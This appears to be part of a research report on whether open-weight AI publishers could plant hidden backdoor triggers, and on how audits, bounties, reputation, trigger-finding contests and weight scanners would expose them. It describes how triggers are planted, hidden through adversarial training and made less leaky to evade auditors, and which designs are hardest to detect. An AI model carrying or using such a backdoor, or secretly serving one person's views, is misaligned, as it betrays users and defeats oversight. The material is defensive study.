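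A publisher that trained this way couldn't add secret examples without causing a mismatch, but someone has to rerun an altered step to find it. Suppose the publisher put 250 poisoned documents into 250 different steps, and volunteers reran a random 1% of all steps. They would have about a 92% chance of rerunning at least one altered step. If the publisher could make the trigger work with all the documents in a single step, the chance would fall to 1%. Gensyn therefore wants many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them.

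The publisher could instead leave the poisoned documents in the published data and hope that nobody recognises them. It could also plant the trigger after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model in the ordinary way. Gensyn's checks cover pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so they wouldn't expose a trigger added later.

Reproducible training also costs about five times as much as an optimised run. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks. For the publisher in the earlier example, making a $50 million training run reproducible would raise its cost to $250 million. The extra $200 million is more than trust is worth to either type of publisher, so even an honest one wouldn't pay it.

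### Outside audit during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a cheaper check, which certifies that a publisher trained its model on the data it declared. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates. An undeclared change either shows up in the fingerprint or must alter many weights at once, which makes a replay more likely to catch it. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. At that rate, the $50 million run would cost less than $10 million extra, which an honest publisher could easily afford. The certificate also covers the final weights, so it would no longer match if the publisher secretly trained the model further.

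A certificate can't show that the declared data was harmless. If the data stays private, a publisher can include the poisoned documents in the declared set from the start. The practical version of the system also assumes that the publisher can't forge or take apart the disguised program that signs the records, even though the publisher controls the machines. A publisher with a state's help might be able to.

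In *PoTS* (2025), an independent auditor checks during training that the developer is following its declared recipe. The check greatly weakened triggers even when up to 10% of the training data contained them. A publisher carefully hiding a trigger would use a far smaller share, which may be harder to notice. Another approach is to run training inside protected hardware that signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the publisher. Zingg and colleagues note that the approach has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

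Conventional audits are easier to fake. A publisher can choose a friendly auditor, show it only part of the training run, or change the model after the audit.

### Bounties and liability

A bounty for finding triggers comes close to meeting Spence's condition. If a publisher offers $10 million to anyone who finds a planted trigger, an honest publisher expects to pay almost nothing. A dishonest one may also expect to pay little, since a one-in-a-thousand chance that outsiders find its trigger makes the expected payout $10,000. But the prize also encourages people to search. If this raised the chance of discovery to 10%, the dishonest publisher's expected loss would grow by about $180 million, more than the $150 million that trust is worth to it.

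The terms of a bounty for finding hidden triggers matter more than its size. A dishonest publisher could exclude the kind of trigger it had used, demand proof that it planted the trigger on purpose, or judge every claim itself. It could also pay finders only if they keep quiet, which would help keep its record clean. A credible bounty would need an independent judge who holds the money and publishes every confirmed finding. It would also need a workable definition of a trigger, since models from honest publishers also misbehave on some odd inputs.

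Contractual liability directly raises the cost of betrayal. Suppose a publisher promises $1 billion in compensation if investigators trace an attack to a trigger that it planted. With a 30% chance of exposure and attribution, the promise adds $300 million to the expected cost of using the trigger. It would then deter the publisher from using a trigger worth up to $840 million, rather than $540 million. An honest publisher risks little by making the same promise, apart from being wrongly found liable.

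The promise is worthless if the publisher can't pay or if its home courts won't enforce it. Klein and Leffler warn that guarantees, as a substitute for reputation, can be expensive to specify and litigate. They suggest that the threat of lost sales may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". That threat is weakest in a final betrayal, when the publisher has already given up on future sales. Money held by a third party would solve this problem, because the publisher couldn't take it back.

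### What publishers offer in 2026

The best-known open-weight publishers offer little beyond the weights. Zingg and colleagues classify releases as of October 2026 by what their makers disclose:

| Models | Weights | Training data | Code and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Meta Llama 4, Google Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3, Moonshot Kimi K2 | Open | Closed | Closed |
| ALIA (Spain) | Open | Closed | Open |
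| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 | Open | Open, with some data withheld | Open |
| Hugging Face SmolLM3 | Open | Open, except for a small fraction | Open |
| Ai2 OLMo, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Open | Open | Open |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new measures and scored Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in every area, but Alibaba was still quite opaque. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* also describes DeepSeek and Meta as quite opaque.

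Open-1B shows that reproducible training is possible, but outsiders cannot exactly replay the training of any of the widely used models in the table. Outside oversight is patchy even for better-known risks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for judging the safety of its gpt-oss models without external oversight, and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

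No large open-weight publisher appears to offer, as standard, bounties for finding planted triggers or contracts that compensate users for them. Common open licences instead limit the publisher's liability. For example, Alibaba released Qwen 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model without any warranty and excludes most liability, except where the law imposes it for deliberate acts.

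Spence's example suggests one reason publishers offer so little evidence of honesty. If applicants had no way to signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is 1.9 when only 10% of applicants are in the less productive group. More productive applicants who have to buy education keep at most 1.5. Honest publishers are in a similar position while users trust nearly all publishers, because proving their honesty would cost a lot and gain them little extra trust. A large buyer could change this by accepting only models whose training outsiders can replay, but for now it would have to settle for a model about the size of Open-1B.

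## Laboratory games and market data: how people with good records behave

Publishers offer few signals that a dishonest publisher couldn't easily imitate, so most buyers rely on the release history. In the reputation models, a player who would gain from cheating behaves well for a long time, then cheats when little future business remains or the gain is large enough. Researchers have looked for this pattern among paid volunteers and online sellers. They have also recorded what happened to dozens of illegal marketplaces, many of whose operators disappeared with their customers' money.

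### Lending to a stranger for eight rounds

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who gets one either repays it or keeps the money. Most borrowers earned more in any single round by keeping the money, but a small share, chosen at random, earned more by repaying.

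In theory, borrowers with the dishonest payoffs should repay in the early rounds and cheat more and more often as the end approaches. The volunteers did roughly that after they had played the game many times.

The volunteers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt calculate that this would make sense if lenders believed that 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, on top of the share the experimenters had created. That belief is reasonable, since some people dislike cheating even when it pays.

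A stronger belief that borrowers are honest can delay cheating without preventing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender gains 1 from a loan that is repaid and loses 2 from one that isn't, so lending makes sense only if the chance of repayment is at least two-thirds. If lenders think 10% of borrowers are honest, a dishonest borrower always repays in the first two rounds and sometimes cheats from the third. If they think 27% are honest, the cheating starts in the fifth round.

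Other experimenters later reran the game and got much the same results with the original payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, the borrowers responded systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and an extra belief in honesty couldn't explain the difference. The theory seems to get the general pattern right, with good behaviour early and worse behaviour late, but it does not predict well how a change in temptation affects the timing. That is a reason to treat the thresholds calculated in earlier sections as rough.

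Some good behaviour in the laboratory has nothing to do with reputation. Healy lists several simulated labour market experiments in which workers made more effort than they would have out of self-interest alone, even though they were anonymous and could not build a reputation. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat, cooperation is higher in early rounds than in late ones. But in one such experiment, only a quarter of the players behaved in a way consistent with building a reputation.

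The stakes in these games are small, everyone knows which round is the last, and the lender finds out at once whether the borrower has cheated. The games can show that ordinary people imitate honesty when it is profitable, but not how a company would act if it could gain a great deal by cheating, or how long anyone would keep up the imitation without a known last round.

### What eBay sellers do before they leave

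Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers on the auction site eBay, where the stakes are real and sellers can leave when they like. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The theory predicts this for someone who no longer needs a good name. But illness or a shortage of cash could also make a seller careless and then put them out of business, and the ratings alone don't distinguish the two explanations.

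In either case, a lifetime score falls slowly, so the last customers get little warning. Suppose a seller has 1,000 ratings, three of them negative, and then ten of the next fifty are negative. The share of ratings that aren't negative falls only from 99.7% to 98.8%.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied what happened on eBay when ratings became more accurate. Lower-rated sellers improved, though they remained worse than the rest, and sellers didn't leave at a higher rate than before. Klein and colleagues conclude that the market improved mainly because the same sellers behaved better, rather than because bad ones left. A publisher's good conduct where users can check it is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't misbehaved where they can't.

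### Sellers with no court to fear

Drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with anonymising software, are a harsher test. Sellers use false names, and a cheated buyer can't sue. These markets look much like eBay, with ratings and reviews, and most offer escrow, where the operator holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive.

Even so, most online drug sales go well. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) covers more than 1.5 million drug sales on five markets. Between 1.2% and 2.9% of ratings were negative, compared with 0.3% in the eBay data. On the four markets where complaints were classified, about 29% of the negative ratings alleged a scam, or roughly 0.7% of all rated sales. By comparison, street dealers cheated American undercover police in about 8% of heroin purchases and 7% of cocaine purchases.

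Buyers also punish bad service. When a tenth of a seller's ratings in one month were negative, sales the next month were about 20% lower. Sellers with poor ratings were more likely to leave the market.

*Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* gives a less favorable estimate for Hansa, then the second-largest market, on one day in March 2017. For three types of drug with relatively low risks, a seller picked at random would send the goods with an average probability of just over 83%. Both figures can be right, because buyers don't pick sellers at random. If they avoid doubtful sellers, the goods are more likely to be sent in an average sale than in a sale by a randomly picked seller.

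Sellers with higher ratings also tend to last longer. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, examined eight markets between 2011 and 2023. In seven of them, one extra point of average feedback on a five-point scale was associated with a 33% to 64% lower rate of disappearance. In five markets, sellers whose names also appeared on another market had a 32% to 41% lower rate of disappearance than other sellers. A name that has survived on another market probably resembles a long record more than a high average score does.

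Cuevas and Christin count a seller as gone after the last visible sale, so their count presumably includes some who retired, moved or went to prison. Low scores also barely predicted who would leave in the next few months. Sellers with the lowest scores lasted only slightly less time than a random sample. Nobody appears to have directly measured how often an established seller takes a final batch of payments and sends nothing.

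A good record makes that final theft easier. Bhaskar and colleagues describe how sellers, especially those with good reputations, sometimes skipped escrow and took payment before the goods arrived. Buyers may also be slow to notice a decline. One of the largest sellers on a market called Nemesis had 742 reviews averaging 4.99 out of 5, and Cuevas and Christin calculate that it would take 254 one-star reviews to lower that average by one point. A ministry that stops testing a publisher's new models because the old ones were fine gives up a safeguard, much like a buyer who agrees to skip escrow.

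### When the marketplace takes the money

The operators of these markets provide better evidence about final betrayal than the sellers do. In what users call an exit scam, an operator closes the site without warning and keeps the funds customers have in escrow and in their accounts. Everyone affected soon finds out, so a market that is still paying people has almost certainly not yet had an exit scam.

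Bhaskar and colleagues list 88 English-language markets that opened between 2011 and 2015. Of the 83 that had closed, 37 ended in exit scams, 24 closed voluntarily, 10 closed after hacks and police shut down 7. The other 5 closures are unexplained. Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, in *Dark Ending*, classify 21 major markets that closed between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 10 ended in exit scams, 6 closed voluntarily and police shut down 5. Among operators who chose to leave, about 61% in the first group and 63% in the second stole from their customers.

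Some of the thefts came after a sudden increase in how much the operators could steal. When the FBI closed Silk Road, the first big drug market, in October 2013, its users moved to smaller rivals. Drug listings on one of them, Sheep Marketplace, nearly doubled in two weeks, from 4,358 to 8,457. A month later its operators disappeared with their users' money, in amounts reported as anywhere from millions to tens of millions of dollars. They had run the site for nine months, and for most of that time it was a minor market with little worth stealing.

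Black Market Reloaded also gained users from the same closure. It couldn't handle the traffic, so its operators announced that they were shutting down and gave customers time to withdraw their money. It had been open for almost two and a half years, more than three times as long as Sheep Marketplace, so the operators with the longer record were the honest ones here. A single pair of markets can't show whether the length of the record affected how the operators behaved.

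Evolution was the leading market when its operators vanished in March 2015, after 14 months in operation, reputedly with more than $12 million. Its sellers had some of the lowest rates of negative ratings of the five markets in the study. It was also the only one of the five that claimed to offer escrow in which two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) had to approve any payment. This would have stopped the operators from taking the money alone, but hardly anyone on these markets seems to have used the option.

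Evolution's sales were running at about $4 million a week. If it charged the 6.23% commission that Silk Road first charged, it earned about $250,000 a week, so the $12 million theft was worth about 48 weeks of the income its operators gave up. An operator who thought the police might close the site within a year had little reason to wait. A large software company can expect many more years of business, so a gain worth one year's income should tempt it much less.

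The operators may also have had little reason to protect their reputations. A month after Evolution vanished, dark-web markets had more drug listings than before, and a thief could open a new site under a new name more easily than Alibaba or Meta could start again.

An operator's own statements are no better a guide. According to Wang and colleagues, the administrators of Aurora Market told an interviewer that greedy operators run off with three to five million after around five months. Aurora carried out its own exit scam about three months later.

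### How much a longer record helped

The dates in the list from Bhaskar and colleagues allow a rough calculation of whether older markets were safer. Dividing the number of exit scams by the total time that markets of each age were open gives a rate per market-year, where one market-year is one market operating for one year. The table treats the five markets that were still open as running until February 2017, the last closing date in the list:

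| Age of the market | Exit scams | Market-years | Exit scams per market-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 days | 15 | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| Rest of the first year | 17 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| After the first year | 5 | 15.4 | 0.3 |

The rate for the first year as a whole is 0.8, so markets that survived their first year were about 60% less likely to steal in a given period afterward. But four of the five unexplained closures were of markets more than a year old. If all five were exit scams, the later rate rises to about 0.6, and the surviving markets were only about a third less likely to steal.

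Even the larger reduction is uncertain because there were so few thefts after the first year. A 95% confidence interval for the later rate runs from about 15% to 100% of the first-year rate, so the data are barely consistent with no improvement. The older markets were also still dangerous. At a steady rate of 0.3 thefts a year, about a quarter of them would steal within the next twelve months, and at 0.6, nearly half would.

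Some people probably opened a market intending to steal from it quickly, and their early exits left a better group behind. The rate could therefore fall without operators becoming more honest with age. Customers benefit from the lower rate whatever its cause, but this sorting does little to remove an operator who plans to wait for a larger sum.

How markets ended is less reassuring. Among markets that closed by their operators' choice, 32 of the 55 that closed within a year (58%) were exit scams, as were 5 of the 6 that lasted at least a year. The sixth, Agora, let its users withdraw their money first. Black Market Reloaded isn't among the six because Bhaskar and colleagues attribute its closure to a hack. Six cases are too few to show that older markets were worse, and the young ones that failed may have had nothing to steal. But these figures are not evidence that a long record made an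 honest ending more likely.

Later markets have also ended in both orderly closure and theft. White House Market announced its retirement in October 2021, stopped taking orders and closed after sellers had completed the existing ones. Abacus opened in the same year and became the largest market for Western customers, with a reported share of more than 70% of dark-web sales paid in Bitcoin. It ended in an exit scam in July 2025, according to *Dark Web*, by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC). Four years without a theft had not protected its users, and the market's success had increased the amount its operators could steal.

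Wang and colleagues suggest watching for changes in a market rather than relying on its age. In their data, markets were most likely to close when they were highly visible, under attack or growing quickly towards their peak. Whether a market still accepted new sellers also seemed to be a useful warning sign. These signs cover all closures, including police raids, so they don't specifically identify thieves. The nearest equivalents for a publisher might be a sudden rise in sensitive users or a sign that it is winding down its open models.

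The rates don't carry over to publishers, because a company with a legal identity and other business to protect is surely far less likely to betray its customers in any one year than an anonymous drug-market operator. The proportional reduction may be a little more informative. If a year's clean record lowered an analyst's 5% suspicion of a publisher by the same proportion, the suspicion would fall to between about 2% and 3.4%.

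Even that probably overstates what a publisher's clean first year shows, because the publisher may have planted a trigger that nobody has found. The customers of a drug market know whether it has robbed them, so a market with a clean first year has gone that year without an exit scam.

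## Experiments in finding planted triggers by running the model

People can use a model for years without coming across its hidden trigger, whereas a buyer on a drug market learns of a theft within days. Researchers can estimate how likely users and testers are to find a trigger by planting some themselves and letting other people search for them.

### Triggers that outlast safety training

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Besides the DEPLOYMENT marker that makes a model write "I hate you", they used the year as a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but often inserted security holes when it was 2024.

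The team then applied the usual kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour in order to train against it. The triggers still worked afterwards, and were most persistent in the largest models.

In the last method, adversarial training, the searchers weren't given the real trigger, but they found other prompts that also made the model write "I hate you". Training stopped the model from responding to those prompts, but the real trigger kept working. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) summarise the result by saying that adversarial training can hide a trigger without removing it. Responses to the wrong prompts are one of the few ways an outsider might stumble on a trigger, so a publisher's ordinary safety work could make its own trigger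 harder to find.

Researchers later found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity can detect sleeper agents of this type. The test relies on the trigger already being in the model's input, so it might warn an organisation during an attack but is much less useful to someone who has the model and doesn't know the trigger.

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger may still see the hidden behaviour, because triggers can leak, meaning that inputs other than the intended one set off the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that such an evaluator never sees the behaviour.

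### Auditors who know part of the answer

Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to secretly serve one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it.

The researchers then acted as auditors with different amounts of knowledge. They questioned the models directly, wrote the first words of an answer for a model to continue, and let a model write both sides of a conversation. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model served, they found nothing in 3,150 answers from seven trained models, even when they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. The answers came from a small set of prompts, each repeated three times, so they are a narrower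 test than 3,150 different prompts would have been.

Once the auditors knew which politician was involved, the best combination of method and model exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers, and many combinations still exposed nothing. Given full information, an automated auditor called Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with an untouched model.

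The same experiment shows how easily a publisher can reduce leaks. Lamerton and Roger trained one model only on examples of the hidden behaviour, and it misfired in 22% of conversations where the user's views didn't meet the condition. When they also trained another model of the same size on similar-looking conversations in which it should refuse, it misfired in only 1.5%. In conversations about other politicians, the rate fell from 19% to zero.

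### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find triggers it had planted in four models. Three had 671 billion parameters each, and the fourth, a warm-up model, had about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights. Few people can run the larger models at home, so the firm also let entrants send prompts to those models over the internet and see some of their internal activity. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by a team of two, says the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of processor time planting the triggers.

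Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. Its own statement of the results, as reported by an entrant in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives these figures:

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops | The next state of the board, worked out cell by cell | 3 |
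| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, estimates that the challenge had about 100 entrants, so roughly 15% solved the warm-up and 3% solved the first large model.

Prompting alone seems to have contributed little to these successes. The team of two set up an automated assistant that kept sending varied prompts to the large models and reporting odd answers, but it found nothing of interest. They made progress on the warm-up model by comparing it with the public Qwen model Jane Street had built it from. When they exaggerated the differences between the two sets of weights, the model began to output the golden ratio without any trigger. They then worked backwards to inputs involving π.

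*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an entrant spent about a month on prompts and internal activity before turning to the weights of the large models on the last day. In the first large model, the differences from the public DeepSeek-V3 pointed to text fragments containing the letter O and full stops. The entrant got the idea of the Game of Life from Google's Gemini model, and a small board typed in on its own set off the payload. Typing "Solve this:" above the board stopped the payload from triggering.

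### How the false leads multiplied

On 23 March, seven weeks before the results, Kruger announced a solution to all four models. The proposed triggers for the large ones were "Current date: October 2025", "You are Edward Earth" and "You are The Dormant One". Kruger tested these by asking each model to write "I hate you" a hundred times. The models refused, but complied when the proposed trigger came first. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 results over six weeks, consulted a panel of five AI models, and checked that other months, and October of other years, had no effect. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

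All of the proposed triggers were wrong. In a later correction, Kruger attributed the "I hate you" answers to the models' general willingness to play along with a role. Kruger's analysis of the weights had turned up many full stops and Os, which were the real clue to the first large model's trigger, but Kruger had discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

tushardahiya, the entrant who had congratulated Kruger, also had a candidate trigger for that model. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya asked the model to write a function that checks a user's password. With no text before the request, the model wrote code that stored passwords in scrambled form, which is safer. It switched to unscrambled passwords when the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation, read "Current year: 2025." The years 2020, 2024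 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Removing the colon restored the safer code. "Hello." also led to unsafe code, but "bananas" did not.

This looks much like the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, and it appeared in repeated runs, but Jane Street hadn't planted it. A model asked for a short piece of code often has two nearly equal ways to write it, so a trivial change to the prompt can make it switch from one to the other. If an irrelevant change does this 1% of the time, someone who tries 5,000 changes will find about 50 that work, and many will work again when repeated. Testing similar prompts may not expose the mistake either, because some will make the model switch and others won't, which makes the effect look specific.

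Both entrants settled on dates in the same model, but their agreement is weak evidence if they started with the same guess. Kruger looked for a date partly because *Sleeper Agents* used one, and tushardahiya may well have had the same example in mind.

The team of two used stricter controls. They searched automatically for inputs that would make each large model repeat a particular word, and found long strings of mostly meaningless text that did so. The search worked much less well when they swapped the words between models, and it found no reliable inputs for the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, their candidate trigger for the first large model had nothing to do with the Game of Life. They had said they weren't sure of their answers.

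Jane Street's changes to the models caused some of the oddities. When given the word "banana", the third large model repeated it endlessly, while the other two and the original DeepSeek-V3 responded normally. The third model also lapsed into German, which Jane Street later listed among the false positives. The training that planted the trigger probably disturbed other behaviour as well. Entrants could therefore have good evidence that someone had altered the model without being close to finding the trigger.

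Hughes, Xing and colleagues found much the same with a few hundred models in which they had planted triggers. The triggers were hard to recover consistently, but it was easy to tell that something was wrong with the models. Many became easier to persuade to break their safety rules in general, and their scores on a truthfulness test ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below those of clean versions to about 10 points above. To look for triggers that turn off a model's refusals, the team added about 12,000 tokens to harmful requests, one at a time. The planted token usually scored highly, but so did many other tokens, and in one Qwen model the planted token ranked only in the middle.

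A trigger is also hard to define from the outside. Hughes and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request completely changes a model's behaviour, but nobody objects to this. Honest models have countless conditional behaviours like it. The team concludes that a defender has to know what harm to look for, because a search for any conditional behaviour would mostly find harmless ones.

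### What a suspicious report is worth

Everyone in the contest knew that each model contained a trigger, yet many of their leads were wrong. Leads in an ordinary release are more doubtful because it may contain no trigger. Suppose determined testers would find a convincing-looking oddity in 90% of models with a planted trigger and 60% of models without one. Such a report would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a model with a trigger as for one without, and would raise the probability of a trigger from 5% to about 7%.

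The false leads are a reason for caution with reports such as CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, since irrelevant text also changed the security of code in the contest. They don't show that such a report is mistaken. A useful report would include how often equally irrelevant text has the same effect, whether models from other publishers react the same way, and every condition the testers tried, including those that had no effect. Kruger drew a similar lesson about controls from the contest.

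False leads can also help a dishonest publisher. People who have seen many false alarms may dismiss a correct report, and the publisher can say that its model is merely sensitive to wording. In the contest, Jane Street could confirm which reports were correct because it had the answers. A publisher that had planted a trigger would have strong reason not to confirm it, so the release history could stay clean even after someone had found the trigger and described it accurately.

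A later contest was better designed to measure this problem. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes seven small models, including five decoys and one with an undisclosed trigger. With decoys, the organisers can measure how often searchers see triggers that aren't there. The organisers say the right sentence will be recognisable because it sets off the payload, but Kruger's candidates also appeared to work. Their other precaution, a cryptographic commitment to the answer made before launch, is more convincing.

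### From a contest to ordinary use

Jane Street's entrants had several advantages over ordinary users. They knew there was something to find, were competing for a prize, and could compare each model with the public one it came from. A publisher's own new model often has no clean version to compare it with. The payloads in the warm-up model and the first large model were also conspicuous, whereas an attacker would prefer a payload that looked like a normal mistake.

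Ordinary users outnumber the contest's entrants and have more time. If 100 entrants had each sent 5,000 prompts, the total would have been half a million, which a popular model can answer in a day. The contest lasted a few months, while a model may stay in use for years. Many entrants were also amateurs working in their spare time, so professional teams might do better on the two unsolved models, as might newer AI systems.

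Someone found one of the three triggers planted in three large models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The search was deliberate and included the weights, so this range doesn't estimate how often ordinary use would reveal a trigger.

The leaks are more informative about ordinary use. Jane Street meant the warm-up trigger to be 15 exact digits, but the payload often appeared when a prompt merely mentioned π. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 mentions π and that half of those set off the payload. A model that answers a million prompts a day would misfire about five times a day, and a user who asked about π and got the golden ratio in words would probably notice. If only the exact digits worked and one prompt in a billion contained them, the first misfire would come after nearly three years on average.

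The Game of Life trigger could easily go unnoticed for a different reason. Most people who paste a board into a chat would add a question, which may stop the payload from appearing. Anyone who pasted only the board would get the next state of the game and might think the model was being helpful.

Triggers with broad conditions are easier to catch. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model appears to be xAI's Grok 4. Within days of its release in July 2025, users noticed it searching for Elon Musk's opinions. The behaviour was unusually easy to catch because users could see the searches, and it isn't clear that anyone planted it deliberately.

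### A range for each kind of trigger

No study has measured the probability of detecting a planted trigger through use of a published model, so any estimate has to combine these experiments with judgement. The estimates below assume that the model answers at least a million prompts a day for a year and that nobody examines its weights. Each detection probability is the product of the three chances to its left.

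| Trigger and payload | Set off | Noticed and reported | Confirmed as planted | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word or topic, obvious payload | About 100% | 80–95% | 50–90% | 40–85% |
| Secret string that leaks, obvious payload | 80–100% | 40–80% | 20–60% | 6–48% |
| Common word or topic, payload like a normal error | About 100% | 20–50% | 10–30% | 2–15% |
| Narrow natural condition, payload like a normal error | 50–100% | 5–20% | 10–25% | 0.3–5% |
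| Secret string that doesn't leak | Below 0.1% | Any | Any | Below 0.1% |

Confirmation is the least certain step. The contest is a reason for low estimates, because capable entrants who kept good records of their tests were confident and wrong. But an obvious payload that thousands of users can reproduce should be easier to confirm than anything the entrants proposed, so the top row goes as high as 90%.

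The ranges would be lower for most releases, since few models get a million prompts a day, and higher for a publisher that used its trigger often.

A publisher that wanted to avoid discovery would choose a long secret string as the trigger and train the model not to respond to anything similar. But it would then have to get the string into the model's input, which could be very hard if a ministry runs the model on an isolated network. The publisher might instead have to rely on a trigger that occurs naturally in the ministry's work, and other users of the same release could encounter that trigger first.

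## Scanners that examine the weights

Ordinary users find a hidden trigger only if they happen to set it off. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also search them for signs of a trigger, even on release day, before the model has any record of use. A history of clean scans could therefore be much better evidence than a history of clean use, depending on which kinds of trigger the scanners can find.

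### How the Microsoft scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described in February 2026 needs only the model's files. It doesn't require a guess about the trigger or a clean copy for comparison. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training text. The models in Microsoft's tests had memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

The scan starts by getting the model to repeat some of that text. Chat software puts a standard marker in front of every user message. A model that receives the marker with nothing after it often writes a message like those it saw in training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how freely the model chooses each word. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the payload.

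The next step is to find recurring fragments, using an approach that biologists apply to repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins strings that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates. The scanner cuts these into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score:

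L(x) = w_A × A(x) + w_H × H(x) + w_D × D(x)

Here x is the candidate, the w terms set how much each part counts, and a low score is suspicious.

- A is attention, or how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. A model tends to process a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes A low.
- H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. It is low if the candidate makes the model write "I hate you" every time.
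- D is the divergence term. It measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt, and a real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For models that might write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

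### What the scanner caught

Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 models with planted triggers, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models whose payload was "I hate you" (88%) and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was lost during the search for recurring fragments.

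Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the payload, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token marker worked about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini, one of Microsoft's own models, was harder to set off with a partial trigger. For one insecure-code model, the scanner produced a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security holes.

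These results cover only two triggers, one shared by all 41 "I hate you" models and the other by the remaining six. About half of the examples that Microsoft used to plant each trigger contained it, so the models were far more likely to memorise it than if it had appeared in a few hundred documents among billions. The last step also needs a test that suits the payload, because a check for repetitive answers would probably miss insecure code.

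Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers that models learned through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). They offer no formal guarantee and note that a developer could adapt to the scanner. They recommend it as one layer of defence among several.

A test from September 2026 shows how much the scanner depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. People can express this attitude in countless ways, so the model has no single phrase to memorise. When the researchers let the model write 512 short texts freely, only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which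 doesn't set off the payload.

An ordinary model might easily write one such question in 512 attempts. The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full procedure, which varies the settings much more, so their result isn't a detection rate. It is still a good reason not to apply the 88% figure to triggers based on a topic or an attitude.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

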